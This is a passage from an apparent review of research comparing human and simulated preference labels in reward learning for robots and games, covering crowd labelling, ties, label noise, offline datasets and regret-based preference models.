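Real people probably seldom give consistently reversed answers unless they have misread the instructions or confused the keys. A single trust value can't describe a person who applies a different standard. Ben judges the walking robot by steadiness, while Carl judges it by distance but carelessly. Both agreed with the oracle on 70% of pairs, so they could end up with similar trust values, and the method would then treat Ben's considered choices as carelessness. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one value per person doesn't capture how a person's reliability varies with the situation.

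Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, address the problem that Ben poses. They simulated 30 users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and speed, and who rated single clips as good or bad. Their algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels, refits the reward models and repeats, and then each group gets its own agent. With three or five groups, these agents satisfied users better on average than one agent trained on everyone's labels, and better than a separate agent for each user, which had too few labels to learn from. These advantages largely persisted when the kinds of noise used in B-Pref altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

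### Where the error settings come from

None of these six papers fitted its teachers' error settings to human data. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues cite no measurements for a beta of 1, a flip rate of 10% or a discount of 0.9, and they caution that each teacher may not match real behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier estimated that their contractors made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, but Lee and colleagues don't use that estimate to justify their flip rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which would make only 5% of labels wrong.

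Later papers mostly reused B-Pref's teachers or varied their settings. Xue and colleagues drew the settings from their own ranges. Li and colleagues took their error rates of 10% to 40% from earlier robustness tests and left user studies to future work. Kim and colleagues added B-Pref's noise to make their simulated users "more closely resemble real humans", but had no human labels to compare them with. Cheng and colleagues collected labels from students but used them only to test the finished algorithm. They list the difference between real noise and B-Pref's as a question for further research.

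Fitting a teacher would not require a large study. Researchers could show people pairs with known reward gaps and count how often they choose the lower total. If a person follows the third and fourth steps of B-Pref's program, the expected rate is

epsilon + (1 − 2 · epsilon) / (1 + exp(beta × gap)).

The error rate on obvious pairs would give epsilon, and the rise in errors on closer pairs would give beta. If people were wrong on 3% of pairs with a gap of 20 and on 28% of pairs with a gap of 2, epsilon would be 0.03 and beta about 0.5. If the error rate stayed near 40% even on pairs with large gaps, a likelier explanation than carelessness would be that people were using a different standard, such as judging the quality of the robot's decisions instead of its total reward.

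## Fifty crowd workers for every comparison

Most designers of these simulated teachers had no human data to fit them to. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues kept the plain oracle and measured how real people differ from it. They showed each pair of clips to 50 people and used the majority's answer as the label, so one person's mistake was unlikely to change it.

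### The design

The robot was Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that moves in two dimensions, and its three tasks were to stand, walk and run. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes the public collection that includes these tasks. The true reward for standing depends on keeping the torso upright and above a minimum height. Walking and running add a reward for forward speed.

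Metcalf and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps on 1,000 labels, collected in ten rounds of 100 from step 10,000 to step 190,000. Participants read a description of the task, then chose one clip, called the two equally good, or answered "cannot tell". The researchers dropped a pair if "cannot tell" won the vote. Other agents trained on an oracle's labels or directly on the true reward.

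The 2,033 participants came from 46 countries and gave about 280,000 answers. Apple, where the researchers work, recruited them through an internal platform whose only requirement was the ability to read English. They were anonymous, so nobody can check how many were novices, though one person gave 1,897 answers and must have become fairly practised.

The crowd and the oracle supplied labels at the same points in training, so the uneven pace that complicated the 2017 and 2018 experiments can't explain the results here. Each result averages ten runs, but the ten runs with human labels aren't independent. In each round the crowd judged one set of 200 pairs per task, and each run used a random 100 of them. Any two runs therefore shared about half their labels, and an unlucky set of clips could have affected all ten.

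### Equal scores until the labels stopped

The table shows normalized returns averaged over two periods. Each is compared with the return of an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round (steps 0 to 190,000) | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round (steps 190,000 to 500,000) | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
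| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of labels worked equally well while labels were still arriving. Afterwards, agents trained on the oracle's labels did better on every task, by a wide margin in standing and a narrow one in running. The standard deviations for the second period are only 0.03 to 0.05, but they may not show how much the ten runs differed. For the standing agents trained on the oracle's labels, the standard deviation is 0.19 in the first period, 0.03 in the second and 0.21 overall. The overall figure could not exceed both of the others if it measured only differences between runs, so it must include change over the course of training.

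Metcalf and colleagues infer that once the agent's behaviour was close to the goal, the crowd could no longer guide it as well as the oracle could. The timing is consistent with this, but also with problems in the earlier labels. The reward model received no new labels after step 190,000, and the agent had 310,000 steps to exploit the model's remaining flaws, as agents did in some of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games. Replacing only the last few rounds of crowd labels with the oracle's would have shown whether the late labels caused the deficit.

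The researchers also conclude that their results justify using oracles to develop reward-learning methods. But they tested oracle and human labels with only one method, so their results don't show whether a method that does better than another with an oracle also does better with people. A developer needs to know this to choose between two methods.

### The first round, on identical clips

After the first round, the agents behaved differently and so produced different clips. But in the first round, no agent had received feedback, so the crowd and the oracle could judge the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. The researchers removed 27 pairs that the crowd couldn't judge. They then trained separate reward models on the two sets of labels, and trained agents on each model for 20,000 steps.

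| Task | Crowd's label matched the oracle's | Normalized return, crowd | Normalized return, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Early in training, the crowd's labels produced better agents than the oracle's on all three tasks, even though between a quarter and two fifths of the crowd's labels differed from the oracle's. The lead didn't last, since the scores over the first 190,000 steps are almost equal.

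Metcalf and colleagues cite running as evidence that very different labels can still produce similar agents. The evidence is weak because running is the hardest of the three tasks, and even an agent trained on the true reward has learned little of it after 30,000 steps. A score of 1.01 means only that the agent trained on crowd labels did as well as another agent that had learned little.

A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The oracle never declared a tie in this round, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. If a fifth of the crowd's labels for running were ties, the crowd and the oracle picked the same clip in 58 of every 80 remaining pairs, or about 73%.

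### What a majority of 50 can remove

If people judge by the true reward but make independent mistakes, a majority vote removes nearly all of those mistakes unless each person is close to guessing at random.

| Chance that one person is wrong | Chance that more than half of 50 people are wrong |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 48% | About 33% |

Ordinary carelessness therefore can't explain why at least a quarter of the crowd's labels differed from the oracle's. Most of the mismatch must come from ties, pairs that nearly everyone finds hard, or a standard that many people share but the oracle doesn't use.

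Majority voting amplifies the more common standard. Suppose 60% of people judge the robot by its steadiness and 40% by its speed. When the two criteria favour different clips, the majority in a group of 50 will pick the steadier one about 90% of the time, so the labels will be nearly uniform even though opinion is divided.

A simple majority also gives careless and careful people the same weight. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) instead estimated each person's reliability from how their answers varied with everyone else's, then weighted their votes accordingly. They tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15, in which most judges were wrong 15% to 40% of the time, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found in people. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. However,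 the method assumes independent errors and requires everyone to judge every pair, whereas Metcalf and colleagues' participants judged an average of 138 pairs each, out of about 6,000.

### Why a tie can be worth more than a choice

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to its ties. At the start of training, most clips show the robot flailing on the ground, but the oracle still picks a winner from every pair. The reward model is then trained to fit that choice using whatever differences there are in the flailing.

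This is plausible, and B-Pref's Equal teacher had a similar advantage on Quadruped. But Metcalf and colleagues didn't remove the crowd's ties or give the oracle a threshold for declaring ties, so they didn't test it directly.

Simulations provide stronger evidence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, used the Equal teacher on ten tasks from the same collection. They changed four existing algorithms so that, when the teacher declared a tie, the reward model also learned to give the two clips similar scores. The average return rose by 27% on eight of the tasks. The other two improved far more because ties made up most of their labels. In one of these, where the agent steers a ball to a target, more than 95% of the labels were ties. The original algorithms scored about 1 out of 1,000, and the changed versions between 165 and 718. But the teacher's ties were always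 accurate, whereas a person may declare a tie because they missed an important difference.

Ties can also help with noisy judges by reducing the variance of the labels. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. If each judge must choose, the label is 1 (for A) 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If judges can declare ties, the label might be 1 60% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06, which leaves less noise to average out in training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove a general version of this result, assuming that the extra option doesn't bias the average answer. They also tested it with labels simulated from a large reward model. Allowing ties raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test set from 76.7% to 80.2% for one language model and from 82.4% to 85.8%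 for another. When every label was a tie, the models learned nothing useful, because giving every response the same score fits all the labels.

People's ties seem to carry information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% when the two models were almost equally popular. But including ties made a small and inconsistent difference in *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to train programs that predict how an environment will change. Those ties were exact, meaning that the two predictions had identical errors.

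### Were the later clips harder to judge?

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the late deficit arises because people struggle to compare two clips that are both close to the goal. Other experiments confirm that similar clips are harder to judge. *S-EPOA* (2024) and *CLARIFY* (2025) both found that people's labels matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward between two clips shrank. In *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of very similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the most similar pairs.

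But in Metcalf and colleagues' own data, people agreed with each other more as training went on. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many judges, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If there were only two possible answers, both equally common, agreement between two randomly chosen people would have risen from 55% to about 73%. The researchers suggest that choosing became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the task became more difficult.

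The three tasks show different patterns, which the overall kappa hides.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit after the last round | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Agreement among people by the eighth round | High on most pairs | High on some pairs, low on others | High on some pairs, low on others |
| Answers in the last round | Mostly preferences | Ties and preferences about equally common | Ties and preferences about equally common |
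| Match with the oracle over all rounds | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Match with the oracle near the end | Rose slightly | Fell | Rose slightly |

The difficulty of the comparisons is a good explanation for the walking results. Many pairs may have contained an obvious failure, which would raise agreement, while others showed two competent walks that people couldn't tell apart. The crowd also agreed with the oracle less often in the last two rounds, as this explanation predicts.

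Difficulty is a poor explanation for standing, where the deficit was by far the largest. Difficult pairs should produce ties and split votes, but people mostly stated preferences and agreed with one another, while disagreeing with the oracle more than on the other tasks. They may have shared a standard that differed from the oracle's. The true reward for standing concerns only the torso, for example, while a person might also care about where the feet are or whether the robot keeps still. Alternatively, a feature of the video may have misled most people in the same way. Metcalf and colleagues didn't examine which clips the crowd preferred, so this is a guess.

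People can knowingly prefer the clip with the lower reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total true reward above it. The paper describes ambiguous comparisons in which most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

Agreement can also rise without people coming to share one standard. In one of Chhan and colleagues' experiments, 11 simulated judges favored a one-legged robot running forward and four favored it jumping high. The two groups disagreed early in training but favored the same clips once the robot had learned to do both, even though no judge's goal had changed.

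The true reward can also miss differences that people would notice. Metcalf and colleagues found that their example of a walk learned from crowd feedback was actually a run, with both feet off the ground at once. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) explains that the reward for walking rises with speed only up to a target, so the agent loses no reward by going faster, and its score doesn't show whether it walks or runs.

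### Keeping only the labels people agree on

If disagreement were mainly error, training on the pairs with the most agreement should produce better agents. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first-round labels. They ranked the 173 usable pairs by agreement and trained agents on the top 100, the bottom 100 or a random 100. The table shows the normalized returns.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
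|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Bottom 100 by agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

High-agreement labels did worse than random ones on standing and walking, and their small lead on running was within a standard deviation. The lowest-agreement labels did worst on every task, so agreement is some indication of a label's quality. The top and bottom groups shared 27 pairs, which probably understates the difference between them.

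Selecting for agreement also changes which comparisons the reward model is trained on. The pairs everyone agrees on are probably the obvious ones, so they may be redundant and leave out finer distinctions. They may also include fewer ties. With the high-agreement labels, the crowd lost its lead over the oracle on standing (0.55 against 0.54) and fell behind on walking (0.56 against 0.69). This result would be expected if the lead had come from pairs that people found nearly equal.

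*RA-DPO* (2026) found a similar effect in language models trained to detect sexist text, using labels from six annotators. Removing the pairs on which annotators split three to three gave slightly worse results than a random selection that kept them, by 1.0 percentage point for one model and 0.4 for another. Training only on those pairs lowered a third model's score from 0.724 to 0.653. Selecting labels by their estimated reliability also hurt performance, because it changed the mix of agreed and disputed pairs. The loss disappeared when the selection kept the original mix.

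In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots designed to be engaging, three annotators judged each pair. One set of reward models was trained only on unanimous pairs, and another on all pairs, each labeled with one randomly chosen annotator's answer. Models trained on the noisier labels were still effective. Tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement, according to the paper.

Instead of discarding disputed pairs, researchers can keep the vote counts. A majority label treats a vote of 26 to 24 the same as a unanimous one, whereas a label weighted by votes would put 0.52 on the winning clip in the first case and 1 in the second. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried a similar approach for language models, using annotators' average preference as the label. Accuracy on a public test of reward models was 0.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary labels, a difference that could easily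 be due to chance. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 votes for every pair, enough to estimate these weights well, but they trained their agents only on the majority's answer.

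## Stored datasets labelled by experts and by novices

When an agent learns while people judge its behaviour, their labels affect which clips they see next. The crowd in Metcalf and colleagues' study could therefore judge the same pairs as the oracle only in the first round. Offline reward learning avoids this problem because researchers record the behaviour once and collect the labels afterwards.

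### Recording first, labelling later

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, describe an early version. They wanted a method that needs neither an accurate simulator nor trial runs on a real robot, which can be expensive and unsafe. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers draw pairs of segments from the recordings.
2. People or a simulated teacher label the pairs.
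3. A reward model learns from the labels and then scores every step of the recordings.
4. An offline learning algorithm trains an agent on the scored recordings. The agent doesn't act in the environment until the final test.

With a stored dataset, people and an oracle can label the same pairs, and the uneven pace of labelling that complicated the early Atari experiments no longer matters. Other researchers can also reuse the labels to test new methods.

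When an agent is trained on a stored dataset, its final score may depend very little on the labels. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour because it can't try other actions and see their results. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) found that on many standard datasets agents did well even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. Equal scores from human and simulated labels are therefore weak evidence that the labels are equally good.

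Most of the experiments below use D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. D4RL scales its scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert agent gets 100.

### Researchers as labellers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled the data themselves because they thought that control tasks need expert feedback and that crowd labels could be noisy. They watched pairs of three-second clips and could declare a tie.

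| Task | Recordings | Labelled pairs per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze: a four-legged robot walks to a goal | Medium maze | 100 |
| | Large maze | 1,000 |
| Hopper and Walker: a robot moves forward on one or two legs | "Replay": practice of a partly trained agent | 500 |
| | "Mixed": half expert, half mediocre | 100 |
| Robot arm: lift a cube or put a can in a bin | One skilled operator | 100 |
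| | Six operators of varying skill | 500 |

Kim and colleagues report that labelling took at most ten minutes per dataset, except for the large mazes and the mixed Hopper and Walker recordings, which took one to two hours. But labelling 500 pairs in ten minutes leaves 1.2 seconds per pair, which is shorter than a single clip. Either the reported times are wrong or the researchers often chose before a clip had finished.

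The labellers' instructions covered more than the true reward measures. For Walker, the true reward is forward speed plus a bonus for not having fallen, minus a penalty for effort. The labellers also had to mark down a robot that was about to fall or was walking on one leg, even if it had travelled further. In AntMaze, they had to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal.

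These rules produced clear disagreements with the oracle. In one AntMaze pair, only the person took the robot's direction of travel into account. In another, the oracle chose the robot nearer the goal even though that robot had flipped over, and the person chose the other one. Kim and colleagues show agreement rates by task only in a chart, and describe disagreement as quite high on every task.

The reward in AntMaze is zero until the robot is very close to the goal, so an oracle that added up this reward would rate most pairs as ties. The oracle in the example must have used some other measure, probably distance, so part of the disagreement may come from a poor choice of simulated teacher.

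Rajaram and colleagues defend scoring agents by the true reward on such datasets because the labellers' instructions closely match it. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that their labellers were experts. But the high disagreement they found undermines both arguments. Labellers can be told to judge the same qualities that the reward measures, such as speed and stability, and still rank a fast stumble differently than the reward does.

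### Human labels and the choice of reward model

The Preference Transformer is a reward model designed for judgments of this kind. The Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards of all steps equally. Kim and colleagues replaced this sum with

Σ w(t) · r(t),

where the reward r(t) can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w(t) on the whole clip. A fall can then count for more than the steps around it. They compared this model with a simple one that scores each step separately and with one that remembers earlier steps but weights them all equally. The table shows average scores over four datasets per row. For the robot arm, they are percentages of successful attempts.

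| Task | True reward | Simple model: oracle / human labels | Memory model: oracle / human | Preference Transformer: oracle / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 59 | 26 / 20 | 39 / 24 | 50 / 49 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84 | 80 / 62 | 86 / 71 | 80 / 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 77 / 73 | 73 / 69 | 78 / 75 |

The two older models did worse with human labels than with simulated ones on all three kinds of task, while the Preference Transformer did about equally well with both. All three models learned from the same human labels, so mistakes in those labels can't fully explain why the older models did worse. The labels probably contained patterns that the older models couldn't represent, although the Preference Transformer may also tolerate mistakes better.

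The best-scoring reward model on Hopper and Walker also depends on the labels. The memory model leads with oracle labels, and the Preference Transformer leads with human labels. This reversal is due to one dataset, the mixed Hopper recordings, where the memory model's score fell from 86 with oracle labels to 39 with human labels, while the Preference Transformer's rose from 39 to 69. On the other three datasets combined, the Preference Transformer leads with both types of label.

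An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, also found that the result of a comparison depended on the labels. Their method, DPPO, has no reward model and trains the agent to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. They compared it with the Preference Transformer combined with either IQL, an offline algorithm that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the recordings, or CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers such estimates. They reused Kim and colleagues' labels for Hopper and Walker and did their own labelling for HalfCheetah, a running robot.

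With human labels, DPPO averaged 79 on these tasks, the IQL version 68 and the CQL version 62. With simulated labels, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as before, but the CQL version's score dropped sharply, which is surprising because the simulated labels matched the true reward perfectly. The ranking stayed the same, but a developer who had tested only with simulated labels would have dismissed the CQL version, even though it scored only six points below the IQL version with human labels.

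An and colleagues left out AntMaze because of a bug. The recordings come from episodes with randomly chosen goals, but the test environment always uses the same goal. When they corrected the test, the medium-maze scores of IQL agents trained on the true reward fell from 62 and 66 to below 2. AntMaze results from the uncorrected version, including those in the table above, therefore deserve little weight.

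### A hundred novices with instructions

For *Uni-RLHF*, researchers paid about 100 crowd workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, to label recordings from D4RL, Atari games and a driving simulator. None had experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers collected 2,000 labels for each of the robot datasets and Atari games, and took several steps to improve them:

- Workers read a description of the task and rules for judging it.
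- They saw five examples that the researchers had labelled, with a detailed explanation of each.
- For Atari, the researchers asked them to play the game for at least ten minutes first, twice as long as in the 2017 experiment.
- The researchers mixed in some pairs they had labelled themselves and discarded work that matched these answers too rarely.
- They also reviewed labels as they came in and rewrote the task descriptions to address common problems.

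One study tested three measures for improving label accuracy on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 segments, and crowd workers then labelled samples of 100 under three conditions. Accuracy was lowest when workers saw only the task description. It rose when they also saw examples, and rose again when a filter was added, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

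Part of the last increase comes from selection, because the filter removes work that disagrees with experts, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining workers judged any better than before. The task also suited novices. The rules favoured the car that finished the turn or avoided a crash. Speed mattered only if these rules didn't settle the question, and workers could declare a tie if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Few people could see such a small difference in a video, so most pairs must have had an obvious winner or the display must have shown the speeds. The test didn't cover tasks that take more judgment, such as deciding whether a robot is "about to fall", and it didn't measure whether playing the Atari games helped.

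### Crowd labels against simulated ones

The researchers trained agents on the crowd's labels and on labels from an oracle. They used a simple reward model and their own version of the Preference Transformer, and added a third offline algorithm, TD3BC. The table shows average scores, with three runs per dataset.

| Datasets and algorithm | True reward | Simple model: oracle / crowd labels | Transformer: oracle / crowd |
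|---|---|---|---|
| 9 walking, hopping and running, IQL | 82 | 74 / 73 | 70 / 69 |
| The same 9, CQL | 78 | 51 / 50 | 52 / 56 |
| The same 9, TD3BC | 76 | 75 / 52 | 63 / 72 |
| 6 AntMaze, IQL | 57 | 59 / 56 | 58 / 56 |
| 9 robot hand, IQL | 59 | 53 / 49 | 55 / 54 |

With IQL, crowd labels did almost as well as oracle labels, but a difference would have been hard to detect on many of these datasets. On four of the nine robot-hand datasets, every IQL agent scored below 7, including the one trained on the true reward. Three others consist of expert recordings, which agents can learn from by imitation, without a good reward function. The researchers excluded expert recordings from the Atari tests for this reason but kept them for the robot hand.

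With TD3BC, the simple reward model won on seven of the nine datasets with oracle labels, but the transformer won on seven with crowd labels. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the simple model lost more from the switch to human labels. CQL's results are erratic. On the Hopper replay recordings, it scored about 2 with oracle labels under either reward model. With crowd labels, it scored 2 under one reward model and 53 under the other. The sharp drop An and colleagues saw could therefore reflect CQL's instability rather than a general advantage of human labels.

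In all five Atari games, agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than those trained on the oracle's labels. The lead was smaller than the variation between runs in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, but larger in Breakout and Qbert. In Qbert, agents averaged 11,302 points with crowd labels, 8,171 with the oracle's labels and 11,013 with the true reward. *Uni-RLHF* attributes the advantage to people noticing details that a score leaves out. But for Breakout and Qbert, workers were told to prefer the clip that scored more, which is also the oracle's rule. If they did use other details, they probably did so mainly when neither clip scored.

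The driving results are more informative because they measure how often the car completed the task rather than how much of the oracle's reward it collected.

| Driving task | True reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Turning left | 53% | 52% | 70% |

On the left turn, training on the crowd's labels outperformed training on the true reward by 17 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points for each. In one example, the car trained on the true reward hit a vehicle that had stopped ahead of it, while the car trained on crowd labels waited. The reward function subtracts 40 points for a collision and 0.3 for every tenth of a second, and includes six other terms. The workers' instructions, by contrast, put avoiding a collision ahead of any saving in time. The advantage may therefore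 be due more to the researchers who wrote the instructions than to the workers who followed them, as with the Ant robot in 2017. A comparison with an oracle programmed with the same rules would have tested this.

The methods in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* fitted the crowd labels poorly and gained nothing from choosing questions strategically. The paper suggests that the labels mix several people's preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't capture. *Uni-RLHF* did find a benefit from choosing questions, using new samples of 100 crowd labels. On the Hopper replay recordings, choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed raised the score from 43 to 63. The paper reports a similar gain for AntMaze, but two of the three AntMaze figures are identical, including their standard deviations, to figures elsewhere in the paper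 for agents trained on the full datasets. These may be copying errors, so only the Hopper result is usable as evidence.

### When most labels contradict the true reward

The robot-hand task that Yang and colleagues audited in 2026 belongs to a group of tasks named Adroit. The hand has to turn a pen to match the angle of a target pen. One dataset contains recordings of people controlling the hand, and the other adds recordings of an agent that imitates them. As the first section described, 60% of the human labels in one dataset and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward. Novices probably weren't responsible, because Yang and colleagues took the labels from Kim and colleagues, who used researchers as labellers.

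Since random mistakes alone can't push the expected rate above 50%, a higher rate requires something that reverses answers more often than guessing would.

One possible explanation is that the human judges and the oracle apply different standards. A judge who rewards progress would prefer a clip in which the hand turns a badly misaligned pen most of the way to the target. The oracle adds up reward over the whole clip, so it might prefer one in which the pen was close to the target throughout. For the same task, *Uni-RLHF* settles this conflict by instructing workers to prefer a pen that is already aligned over one that is still turning.

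A coding fault could also explain the contradiction rate of 60%. Kim and colleagues store a 1 when the labeller prefers the second clip, whereas Yang and colleagues' notation uses 1 for the first, so combining the two without converting the labels would reverse them. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but correcting such a fault would change the rate to 40%, which is much closer to what other studies have found.

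How the audit counts ties could also matter. A labeller who declares a tie on 20% of pairs and guesses on the rest would get about half of the guesses wrong, or 40% of all pairs. If the audit counts each tie as a contradiction, the total is 20% + 40% = 60%, even though the labeller doesn't systematically reverse preferences.

The excess could also be chance, since An and colleagues report that each dataset has only 100 labelled pairs. A judge who guessed every time would contradict the reward on at least 60 of 100 pairs about 3% of the time, and on at least 55 about 18% of the time. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the labels don't follow the true reward, but weak evidence that they tend to contradict it.

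Yang and colleagues randomly reversed some of an oracle's labels for the four-legged robot, but did not run this test on the pen labels. Their method's lead over DPPO shrank as the share of reversed labels approached 50%, and they concluded that label quality was the main limit on their method in the pen task.

The pen results do not fit this conclusion well. In An and colleagues' experiments, IQL scored 53 and 43 on the two pen datasets with a reward learned from these labels, and 54 and 51 with the true reward. The standard deviations were between 24 and 37, so the scores are practically the same. Labels that contradict the true reward more often than not did as well as the reward itself, so the scores probably depend little on either, which is the problem Li identified. Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL in their main tests for this reason, but the pen recordings are also part of D4RL.

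Reversing the pen labels themselves would have been a better test. If agents improved, the original labels were probably miscoded, and if nothing changed, the task can't be used to measure label quality. Rajaram and colleagues flipped human labels in stored datasets, which adds errors to those already present. If 25% of labels already contradict the true reward, flipping a random 20% raises the share to 35%. But if 60% contradict it, the same flips lower the share to 56%, so the added noise would slightly improve the labels.

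### Are experts' labels better than novices'?

Kim and colleagues used labels from researchers, and *Uni-RLHF* used crowdsourced labels, for recordings of the same Hopper and Walker tasks. Both teams trained agents with IQL and a transformer reward model. An and colleagues repeated the training on the researchers' labels, but used only 100 of the 500 labels for the Walker replay recordings.

| Recordings | Researchers' labels | Researchers' labels, repeated by An and colleagues | Crowd's labels |
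|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 85 | 60 | 23 |
| Hopper, mixed | 69 | 68 | 111 |
| Walker, replay | 71 | 43 | 57 |
| Walker, mixed | 110 | 110 | 109 |
| Average | 84 | 70 | 75 |

The crowd's average lies between the two results for the researchers' labels. Some of the largest differences between the two groups favour the crowd and others favour the researchers, and one of them depends on the reward model. On the Hopper replay recordings, the researchers' labels look far better with the transformer, but with the simple reward model they scored 12 and the crowd's scored 87. These results do not support the view that control tasks need expert labellers.

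These results also don't establish that novices are as good as experts. The crowd labelled 2,000 pairs per dataset and the researchers 100 or 500, so the crowd may have made up for poorer labels with more of them. The crowd also saw four-second clips, while the researchers saw three-second ones. The workers were paid and had their answers checked, whereas the researchers were labelling for their own project. The crowd's rules for Hopper and Walker were close to the ones Kim and colleagues had written, so the novices were applying a standard set by experts. The results don't show how people judge without such rules.

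Interfaces also differ between studies. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* saw each clip's true reward on the screen and were told to avoid ties and to use the reward as a tiebreaker. In some ambiguous comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total. Even so, comparing people who saw the rewards with people who didn't would mix the effect of the display with that of expertise.

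Only the left-turn test compared novices with experts on the same material, and it measured agreement between their labels, not the performance of the resulting agents. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give both groups the same pairs, instructions, interface and pay, keep every answer, and train agents on equal numbers of labels from each group. They would also need recordings for which reversing the labels makes the trained agent clearly worse.

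## When people judge by something other than the programmed reward

The researchers who labelled Kim and colleagues' recordings often contradicted the true reward, so inexperience can't be the only reason people and oracles disagree. People may also have a different goal, as Ben does when he judges the walking robot by steadiness. Even people who want exactly what the reward function rewards can contradict the oracle, because they don't judge a short clip by adding up its rewards.

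### Two rules for judging a clip

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares two rules. The usual one is summed reward, the Bradley-Terry assumption that choices depend on R, the total reward within each clip. The alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V for the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that a perfect player would collect from there to the end of the episode. When actions have predictable results,

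regret(A) = V(start of A) − (R(A) + V(end of A)).

The first term is the most the agent could have earned when the clip began. The bracket is the most it can still earn by the end, including what it collected on the way. A perfect clip has a regret of zero, and every wasted move adds to it. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to regret as well, except that less is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

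For example, a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall may end just before the crash, when the car has lost no reward. Summed reward ranks this clip above one in which a car loses some reward for a scrape but escapes, whereas regret ranks the escape higher.

The rules can also conflict in a simple grid game. Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move scores −1, except the last, which scores 50. The square behind the van has a coin that never disappears and adds 1 point whenever the van drives onto it, so that move scores 0. Each clip lasts three moves.

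| | Clip A: three moves towards the destination | Clip B: onto the coin, back, onto the coin again |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | −1, −1, −1 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Summed reward | −3 | −1 |
| Value at the start | 46 | 46 |
| Value at the end | 49 | 45 |
| Regret | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 | 46 − (−1 + 45) = 2 |
| Chance of being chosen, by summed reward | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 88% | 12% |

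An oracle that adds up rewards always picks clip B. A person who always picks clip A, because the van in it is making progress, appears to have an error rate of 100% on such pairs, even though their choices are consistent.

### Which rule fits people better

The researchers tested both rules with a larger version of this game, on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1.

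The participants came from the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They learned the rules by playing, with rewards shown as dollars, and were told that the goal was to make the most money. They therefore knew the true reward, unlike the judges in most of the earlier experiments. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

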